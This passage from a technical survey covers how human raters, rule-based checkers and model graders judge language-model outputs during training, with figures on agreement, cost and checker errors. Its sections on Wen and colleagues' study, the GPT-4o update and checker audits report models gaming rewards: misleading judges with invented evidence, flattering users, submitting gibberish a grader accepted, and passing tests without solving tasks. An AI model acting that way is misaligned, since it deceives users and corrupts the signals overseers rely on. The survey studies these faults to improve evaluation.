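A rubric item is a narrower question, such as whether an answer told the patient when to seek emergency care. It makes the standard explicit but limits the judge to what the rubric's author thought of. A critique can cover anything. Professional translators use a more structured form of critique called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, in which they mark each faulty span with the error's type and severity.

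*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, compares preferences, scores and written comments using HelpSteer3, a dataset that contains all three. Preferences alone held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and scores and comments added little. This is partly because the target was itself a preference. Comments helped explain how strong a preference was and why annotators disagreed. The survey seems right to conclude that comparisons are efficient for general quality, but that a developer who wants to fix a particular fault needs written feedback.

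### How long to allow, and what a judgment costs

Careful checking can take a large fraction of the time needed to do the work. For GDPval, experts spent 109 minutes on average reviewing a piece of work that would take a professional 404 minutes to produce.

Most raters have little time to judge an answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most adults would need about 15 minutes to read. Other participants had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

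| Judgment | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced reader checks an answer (Wen and colleagues) | up to 3 minutes | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong |
| Computing student checks a program (Wen and colleagues) | up to 10 minutes | $1 to $9 |
| Professional reviews a piece of work (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 109 minutes on average | about $86 |

The last figure is an estimate from median wages, and Patwardhan and colleagues say it probably understates what such experienced people cost. By that estimate, the professionals cost about $0.79 per minute, similar to the $0.50 to $1.00 for the readers, so nearly all of the difference in cost comes from the time allowed. At $86 each, 10,000 reviews would cost $860,000.

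How people are paid also affects what they report. When Wen and colleagues asked the students how confident they were, students earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one with full confidence, and $2 for answering "50%". A student with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 on average for claiming certainty, which was more than the payment for admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage the 50% answer, and they warn against reading the confidence figures as probabilities. Developers who want raters to report uncertainty honestly have to set payments so that raters can expect to earn the most by stating their true confidence.

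### How often people agree

The best-known early figures on agreement between raters come from InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had about 40 contractors who had taken a screening test rank the model's answers. Pairs of these contractors agreed on which of two answers was better 72.6% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so high agreement doesn't prove that raters were carefully selected.

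In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria for judging a model's replies. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Most cases had exactly two judges, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be chance, because they answered "met" 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.37.

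HealthBench also compares a model grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the physicians, using macro F1, which gives the verdicts "met" and "not met" equal weight however common each is. On this measure, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It scored 0.709, while physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

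In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and a grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7% of the time. These figures count 1 when two judges give the same verdict, 0 when they give opposite verdicts and 0.5 when only one calls a tie. Three professionals judged each sample, comparing pieces of work without being told which came from a model, although the style sometimes gave it away. The comparison leaves out 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. The grader agreed with the experts less when the work came from OpenAI's own stronger models. Agreement among the experts also fell as the models improved, because the work became harder to tell apart from a professional's.

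These differences in agreement understate differences in accuracy. Suppose that every comparison has one right answer, that there are no ties, and that judges err independently. Two experts who are each right with probability $p$ agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Agreement of 70.8% then means that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with such experts 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time, so a 5-point gap in agreement corresponds to an 8-point gap in accuracy. A majority of three experts would be right 92% of the time, so a grader that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is as accurate as one expert but less accurate than a panel of three.

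*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, examines whether it matters which physicians set the standard. Two groups made the same 82,500 rubric decisions. One group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents, who are still in training. The other had 45, nearly all of them fully qualified attending physicians. The groups agreed substantially but unevenly. The hard cases were often replies that sounded plausible but left something important implicit, such as a limit on a medicine or the point at which a symptom becomes an emergency. *ClinConsensus* also compares its automatic grader with each group separately, which is good practice because a grader could match the residents and still miss what senior physicians notice.

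### Why people disagree, and when more judgments help

Raters can disagree because one of them is careless, skipping a line or clicking the wrong button, and would answer differently on another day. They can also disagree because one of them lacks the competence to judge the reply, and cannot see, for example, that a proof has a gap. Careful, competent people can still disagree because they want different things. Two physicians may both read a reply correctly and differ over how much risk a patient should accept before going to hospital.

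A majority vote reduces errors from carelessness, because independent slips tend to cancel out. But it makes errors from lack of competence more likely if most of the judges share a blind spot. The table shows how often the majority is right when judges err independently.

| One judge is right | 3 judges | 5 judges | 9 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 32% | 27% |

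The second row could describe an error so subtle that three in five raters miss it. In that case, a majority vote of nine raters is wrong more often than a single rater is.

Differences of value do not average out either. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer brief answers, 40% prefer detailed ones, and none of them is making a mistake. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly scores the brief answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$ points higher. If training then reaches the optimum of the penalised objective from the first section, with $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies the odds of a brief answer by

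$$e^{0.405/0.1} \approx 58.$$

A model that began with equal numbers of brief and detailed answers would end up giving brief ones 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred them. Hiring more raters would only give a more precise estimate of that 60%.

It's hard to tell how much each cause contributes in practice. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's verdicts to some physicians being stricter than others, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to the particular case. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician was assigned.

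The 81.8% includes both momentary slips and stable differences in how physicians read a case. Separating the two would require physicians to judge the same case twice, which no HealthBench physician did. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a repeat test of this kind in which pathologists looked again at breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline kind of abnormality, and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians judging a model's replies are anywhere near as inconsistent, more votes per case would help a good deal.

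The HealthBench data point most clearly to missing information. A separate group of physicians had labelled conversations by whether they lacked information that could have been asked for, or were ambiguous because medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

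Physicians disagreed no more about questions that medicine cannot settle than about other questions. They seem able to agree on how a reply should handle an open question if they know what is being asked. But labels for open questions and missing context explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying the missing context would not remove most of it.

Two judges per item are too few to resolve disagreements, and most disagreements in HealthBench are one-against-one ties. Three judges give a majority but cost three times as much as one, and a reward model trained on one judgment per item can average out random errors across many items. A sensible compromise is to buy one judgment per item for most of the training data and several for a random sample, and to show some of that sample to the same judges again a few weeks later.

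The developer can use the sample to decide what to do about disagreement. If judges contradict themselves, more votes will help. If they are consistent but an expert with time and reference works overrules them, the developer needs better judges. If qualified judges consistently disagree with one another, someone has to decide what the model should do, or keep both answers and let the user's request determine which applies. Recording only the majority verdict hides that choice. It also makes the scores hard to interpret, because a model that sided with the minority of physicians gets the same score as one that was wrong.

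### Where expertise runs out

Experts make mistakes in their own fields, mostly on the cases where people especially need their help. In one study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists reading breast biopsies matched the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% for atypia.

*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) tested how accurately experts and non-experts answer 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Other people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in the same field as the question got 65% right, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even with full web access and an average of more than half an hour per question. Someone with a doctorate in the wrong field is therefore close to an ordinary rater, so developers who hire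 experts need to match them fairly closely to the questions.

Answer keys written by experts can also be unreliable. Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025, is a collection of very hard questions from specialists in many fields. Later that year FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's makers then organised their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated expert disagreement at about 18%.

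The way the questions were chosen probably made this worse. The exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed. If a specialist wrote a wrong answer key, a model that answered correctly was marked wrong, so the question passed the filter. Reviewers also did not have to verify a justification fully if that would take more than about five minutes. Anyone who picks training questions because the current model's answers are marked wrong runs the same risk, and Zhu and Kang's experiments show that lasting errors of this kind do real damage.

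Longer reviews, a second expert, or a model's critique can each help experts judge somewhat harder questions. None of them helps much when the expert cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one even after seeing the argument for it.

### Training against hurried judges

A judge's limits matter more once training rewards answers whose faults the judge misses. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing people's judgments of a model before and after reinforcement learning. For questions about long passages, they trained Meta's Llama-2-7B against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar answers, and the other from the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots. For programming, they trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B and rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

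The programming reward, which used two tests, was meant to imitate how people check code. Participants in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between actual correctness and human verdicts (0.49).

After the model was trained, 35 readers and 10 computing students judged the outputs without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Correctness had barely changed.

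| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, the readers did worse than chance after training. In the second row, where about half of the answers were right both before and after training, J fell from roughly 0.18 to 0.04. The judges had not become lazier, since readers used their full three minutes in both cases and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model's wrong answers had more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the students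 wrote. One of these programs passed all of a student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary training caused this. They found that the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, which they estimate left 86 to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could not score answers for correctness. The model could therefore not learn to answer correctly, and training could only make it more persuasive. The 2024 paper does not mention the missing text, but its first author told them it was left out deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the full passage either.

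Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer Llama model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The cut passages explain why the model learned so little, but they may not fully explain the reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions.

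The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original title. Real people did accept many more wrong outputs from the trained models, and the criticism doesn't change that measurement. But the passage experiments no longer show that this happens under well-designed training. The programming result is stronger evidence, although the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. The two-test reward had an exploitable error, which is worrying because people check programs in much the same way. A developer can reduce the risk by ensuring that judges and reward models have all the information they need to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, and by having people check a sample of outputs, with no time limit, throughout training.

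### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Human preferences encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering people at the expense of the truth, and even a judge with plenty of time may reward it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who analysed a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had collected. People tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

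On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked useful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

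A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when it arrived, but not whether the advice was good, which the user may find out much later or never. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they used the model. These users liked it, but the test relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem. The automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

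The only objections came from experts inside OpenAI who spend time with each new model before release. Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose clear approval from users over the experts' vague judgment, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see problems in the model's behaviour. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and will let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

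The case is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data in particular than people often assume. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and reports no measurement that separates the effect of feedback from that of the other changes. It still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That suggests using complaints to find outputs for experts to examine, and being much more careful about rewarding a model for praise.

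## Using rule-based checkers

A rule-based checker is a program that compares answers, runs code or verifies proofs. It gives the same result whenever it checks the same output, is unaffected by flattery, and costs very little to run. But it tests only what its designers wrote into its rules, so it can reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones.

### How a checker reaches a verdict

Answer matching suits questions with a short final answer, such as a number or a formula. It takes three steps:

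1. Extract the final answer from the model's text. Prompts usually ask the model to put it in a box, using a typesetting command that the program can search for.
2. Normalise the answer and the reference answer by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as extra spaces, dollar signs or a closing full stop.
3. Compare the two. A simple checker compares them character by character. Others convert both to numbers and allow a small difference, or use algebra software to test whether one expression minus the other simplifies to zero.

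Any of these steps can go wrong. According to Gupta and Joshi, the choice of extraction method alone can change scores on the MATH competition problems by up to 10 points. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that even parsing the reference answer can change the expression. Even a matcher that makes no mistakes checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation.

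Unit tests check a program by running it on set inputs and comparing each result with the expected one. The checker usually accepts the program only if every test passes. For a bug fix in an existing project, some tests failed before the fix and must now pass, while others passed before and must still pass. Passing the tests doesn't show that the program works on other inputs, and it usually doesn't show whether the code is readable or secure.

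A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, in which every definition and step has an exact meaning. Lean breaks the proof into elementary inferences, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that each one is valid and that together they establish the stated theorem. This requires no reference answer, but somebody must have translated the problem into Lean correctly, and the kernel cannot check that translation.

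### DeepSeek's reason for preferring rules

DeepSeek made rule-based rewards popular with its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. The company preferred them to learned reward models because it considered them more resistant to reward hacking. According to Gupta and Joshi, rules were also attractive because they are cheap and need no human labels, and researchers widely assumed they were hard to game.

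How far a rule-based checker can be relied on depends on whether it tests what matters. In one set of logic puzzles that Gupta and Joshi discuss, models were supposed to work out a general rule. The checker was perfectly consistent, but it tested only whether they had labelled the examples correctly. Some trained models learned to exploit this by listing the labels one by one, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

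### Answer matchers mostly reject right answers

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used answer matchers on questions from four mathematical training sets. They compared the matchers' verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 examples (kappa 0.93). On answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, all three matchers had a precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) above 99%. Their recall (the share of right answers that were accepted) averaged only 86%, and it fell to 78% on the hardest of the four sets and below 60% on general science questions.

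Precision depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, so it has to be converted into the share of wrong answers accepted before J can be calculated. If 600 of 1,000 answers are right, a matcher with 78% recall and 99% precision accepts 468 right answers and about 5 of the 400 wrong ones, or 1.2%. Subtracting that share from recall gives a J of 0.77.

Rule-based checkers had lower recall on answers from stronger models. Huang and colleagues explain that stronger models solve more of the complex questions, whose answers are harder for a program to match. A checker that looks adequate at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the model improves.

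*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were right. This figure is a share of the checker's rejections, although later work sometimes quotes it as a false negative rate, which is a share of the right answers. It rises with the proportion of answers that are right. In the example above, the matcher rejects 132 right answers and about 395 wrong ones, so 25% of its rejections are mistakes. If 800 of the 1,000 answers were right and recall stayed the same, 47% of its rejections would be mistakes.

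The choice of matcher makes a surprisingly large difference. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that could not change their mathematical meaning, so that every rejection was certain to be an error. The audit covered four configurations of common matchers:

| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
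| String normaliser used by DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| String, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions, such as 12/36 for 1/3 (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

Math-Verify is a library from Hugging Face, and LaTeX is the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The two Math-Verify configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so readers can't tell how a paper's answers were scored if it names only the library. Many of the failures came from a full stop or a line break after the answer, which a developer can fix in minutes. The configuration in the second row never rejected a right answer that it managed to process. It returned no verdict on the other 12.7%, usually because it could not parse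 the expression, and that problem needs a different fix.

These percentages do not predict error rates in training. Xin counted only the kinds of rewrite that each configuration is meant to handle, so the percentages come from somewhat different sets. Real models also do not produce every kind equally often. For example, a model that never puts a full stop inside the box will never trigger that error.

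### "1/2" and "0.5"

Suppose the reference answer is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5". A character-by-character comparison rejects the answer unless the normalising step converts one form into the other. In Xin's audit, the string normaliser rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals, even though it had the best overall score. A numerical comparison converts both answers to 0.5 and accepts the model's answer.

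Numerical comparison needs a tolerance, because many fractions have no exact decimal form. With a tolerance of 0.01% of the reference, "0.33333" counts as 1/3 and "0.33" does not. Raising the tolerance to 2% would accept "0.33", but it would also accept 101 for a counting problem whose answer is 100. Whole-number answers need an exact comparison, because even a 0.01% tolerance is too loose for large numbers. In Xin's audit, the configuration with that tolerance accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

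When a string matcher accepts "1/2" but rejects "0.5", GRPO trains the model to prefer the fraction. Suppose all four answers in a group are right, and one says "1/2" while the other three say "0.5". Correct judgments would leave the weights unchanged, but the matcher accepts only the fraction, so training discourages everything in the other three answers, including their sound working. If all four say "0.5", the matcher rejects them all and the model learns nothing from the question.

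In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because a model can learn to write answers in a form the checker accepts, such as fractions. The delay still hurts performance when training is short. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with an ordinary rule-based checker reached an average score of 51.8, compared with 54.5 when a second check recovered correct answers that the rule had rejected.

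### Rules and models compared in training

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO to test whether better judgments led to a better model. They kept the matcher's acceptances and used a small language model to recheck its rejections. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks at the best point of each run.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 55.0% |
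| Matcher, then a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3% |
| Matcher, then the same model after training it to verify answers | 55.6% |

The general model added 2.3 points and lengthened training by about a quarter. In tests before the training run, the specially trained version recognised 62% of the correct answers that the matcher had rejected, compared with 49% before its special training, and its precision was also higher. After about 450 training iterations, however, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell. The model being trained had learned to submit a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the grader accepted. The table shows only the best point of each run, so it leaves out the collapse that followed.

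DeepSeek's reason for choosing rules looks sound, since the matcher's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout. But the matcher's rejections also hurt results. On general science questions, where it accepted only 47% of right answers, the second opinion added 3.6 points. *Reasoning over mathematical objects (2026)* likewise found that a strong model grader matters much more when answers are hard to verify. A well-configured matcher is usually a good choice for short numerical answers, but it may discard half of what the model gets right when answers are long expressions or written in words.

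### Unit tests accept wrong programs

For small, fully specified programs, checkers more often accept wrong code than reject correct code. A correct function should pass any fair test, but a wrong one can also pass if the tests miss the inputs on which it fails. When researchers expanded 80-fold the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi.

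Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined how such errors affect training, and registered the main analyses before collecting the data. The experiment used 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. One group of models earned rewards by passing these tests, and the other by passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Everything else was the same, with five runs of 400 steps in each group.

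The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but this barely affected what the models learned. On new problems scored with the larger set of tests, the models trained with that set did only 0.20 points better than those trained with the original tests, and the difference was probably no more than 0.75 points. Results were broadly similar for two other families of small models.

Part of the explanation is that the larger set of tests was also sometimes wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs in the main experiment that the larger set would have rejected, and could confirm errors in only 48% of them. Models already wrote these kinds of wrong programs before training, and the share of such programs did not grow during training. This is reassuring about unintentional mistakes by models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but it offers little reassurance about a larger model,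 or one trained for longer, that learns to pass weak tests on purpose.

Larger programming tasks give a model more room to pass the tests without solving the problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project. When Claude Sonnet 4 tried to pass the tests without solving the problem, the tests for 22.4% of the tasks accepted a fix that behaved differently from the official one. (Gupta and Joshi's figure of 28.5% comes from an earlier version of the audit, which had counted three tasks that passed only with the official fix.) The rate was 57.8% with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, so any such rate depends on the model used as well as on the tests.

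A fix that behaves differently from the official one isn't always wrong. If only differences on inputs described in the problem report count, the 57.8% falls to 21.8%. The attacker had also seen part of the official fix, which a model in training would not see. When the attacker hadn't seen it, a fix that behaved differently passed in 32.0% of tasks.

An attack shows what the tests would accept, while existing training data shows what they did accept. Rajan checked fixes that had passed their tests in three public collections:

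| Collection | Fixes checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

Language models made all of these judgments. For SWE-smith, the figure ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how many reviewers had to agree.

### Unit tests also reject right programs

OpenAI's audits found the opposite error, tests that reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to Rajan, OpenAI had audited 138 hard tasks and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered tasks that models often failed, so this rate doesn't apply to all 500 tasks in the benchmark. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 16% of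 the benchmark would be faulty.

Within months OpenAI had also audited the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that adapting real software projects left some tasks too strict, too vague or misleading. The benchmark's makers then repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, according to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026). When Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version, 23 still accepted a wrong fix.

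The best evidence on both kinds of error comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks also drawn from real projects. Two language models looked for test requirements that a correct fix might not meet, then confirmed each one by writing a reasonable alternative fix that failed the test. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes, or 48% counting only tasks on which both models agreed. The tests also accepted many wrong fixes. On the tasks that survived the audit, at least 26.1% of the 1,854 different fixes that passed the tests broke something that had worked before.

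That is far above the 2 to 7% in Rajan's table, partly because the two audits define an error differently. Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted any confirmed break in existing behaviour, whereas Rajan counted only fixes that fail on a case described in the problem report. The two audits also examined output from different models.

The tests in these collections reject so many correct fixes because developers wrote them for one particular fix. In one SWE-Gym task, the problem report called for a warning that a feature would be withdrawn, but the hidden test required the original developers' exact wording. All eight of the model's attempts in one group added a warning. The two that passed reproduced the developers' sentence, and four failed only because they phrased it differently, so GRPO rewarded the model for guessing the wording.

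Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard. This removes many faulty tasks but does little to improve training, because a task on which every attempt fails hardly changes the weights. In a sample of SWE-Gym's original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had tests that reject correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves are the ones that harm training, and they supplied about a fifth of the groups of attempts from which it learned.

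Zhang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times on each of several sets of 512 tasks:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against wrong fixes | 62.6% | 57.3% |

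Auditing added 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original tasks, while replacing the never-solved tasks gave no consistent gain. Results from single runs overlapped on each benchmark, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The extra tests caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes but made no detectable difference to the scores. They may have helped in a way the scores did not show, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong fixes.

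Whether tests mostly accept wrong programs or reject right ones depends on how completely the task describes what the tests require. For a short function with a full description, the main risk is having too few tests, so wrong programs may pass. For a repair to a real project, a developer needs to check for both errors, and the easiest fix is often to add the missing requirement to the task. In one case, adding one sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

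### How a valid proof can prove the wrong statement

Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mistranslation can make that statement easier to prove than the original problem. For example, the claim that $a - b$ is never negative is false for integers, since $3 - 5 = -2$. But if the translator declares $a$ and $b$ to be natural numbers, Lean evaluates $3 - 5$ as 0, and the claim has a valid one-line proof.

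Contradictory assumptions are even worse. If a translator writes that $n$ is below 5 *and* above 10, where the problem said *or*, no number satisfies the assumptions, so any conclusion about $n$ follows. A model that proves such a theorem has followed Lean's rules, but its reward is a false positive.

Mistranslation can also make a true claim impossible to prove. In ordinary arithmetic, $n - 5 = 0$ only when $n = 5$. With Lean's natural numbers, the equation also holds for $n = 3$, so every honest attempt to prove the original theorem in Lean will fail.

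Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of five Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them confirmed by machine, including statements that were empty or that nobody could prove. They also describe a system that automatically translated answers into Lean and then proved them. Its precision was 84.5%, so more than 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A developer can catch some bad translations by asking a prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions or to prove the opposite of the theorem. Someone who knows both the subject and Lean should still read a sample of the statements.

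### Wrong reference answers

Wrong reference answers cause the same errors on every pass through the data, and even widely used datasets contain them. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions are faulty.

Some disagreements with a reference are harmless. *Theoria (2026)* describes a system that reviews the reasoning behind an answer before certifying it. On a cleaned-up version of Humanity's Last Exam, nine of the 105 answers it certified differed from the answer key. On a generous reading, all nine were defensible because they used a different convention or interpreted the question differently. A disagreement is a good reason to review a question, but the reviewer may find that both answers are right or that the question needs rewording.

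Humanity's Last Exam suggests that a question models always fail may have a wrong reference answer. Such questions are worth auditing first, especially when the model's attempts agree with one another.

### Testing a checker before use

A developer can find most of these faults before training starts:

1. **Try equivalent rewrites.** Take a few hundred reference answers and change only their form: add a full stop, turn fractions into decimals, leave fractions unreduced, reorder the members of a set. Count rejections separately from cases in which the program returns no verdict. Comparing each reference with itself is not enough. In *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance (2026)*, a checker accepted 247 of 248 test inputs, but 201 of those inputs were the reference answers themselves. For code, run a correct solution by someone who has seen only the task description.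 For proofs, include a theorem known to be true and provable.

2. **Try known wrong answers.** Change a sign, add one to small and large numbers, leave out part of the answer, or submit nothing at all. For code, use programs with known bugs. Rajan applied the same idea to 40 scientific tasks by corrupting the correct output files, and five of the checkers accepted clearly wrong results. One of them had tested only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. If a wrong answer gets through and a model writes a new test to stop it, run that test on the reference solution as well. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the model-written tests that ran properly rejected the official fix.

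3. **Check the test cases themselves.** *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains (2026)* gave a checker 100 outputs meant to be valid and 100 meant to be invalid, and asked two people to judge them blind. People overruled the intended label in 2% of cases. Against the corrected labels, the checker made two errors in each direction, for a J of 0.96, give or take 0.04. Most of the errors involved numerical tolerance or different descriptions of the same geometry, which is where its makers should look next.

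4. **Audit the reference answers.** Have an expert solve a random sample without seeing the key, then examine every disagreement. Questions chosen because the model never solves them belong in a separate count. Finding no errors does not prove that there are none. If all $n$ sampled references are right, the true error rate could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence, or roughly $3/n$. *VeRA (2026)* reports an audit of 209 generated questions that found no errors, which leaves room for a rate of up to 1.4%. Many of those questions came from the same templates and shared an answer program, so one mistake could affect several of them. Counting each of the 149 templates once raises the limit to 2.0%.

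## Using another language model as the grader

A language model can grade outputs that fixed rules can't, such as an explanation or a medical reply, and it costs far less than an expert. In the simplest set-up, a program prompts the grader with a question and an output, then records its "yes" or "no" on whether the output is correct. Developers can add a reference answer or a rubric, request a score, show two outputs side by side, or have the grader reason before it decides. They also choose the grading model and how strict it is.

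### With and without a reference answer

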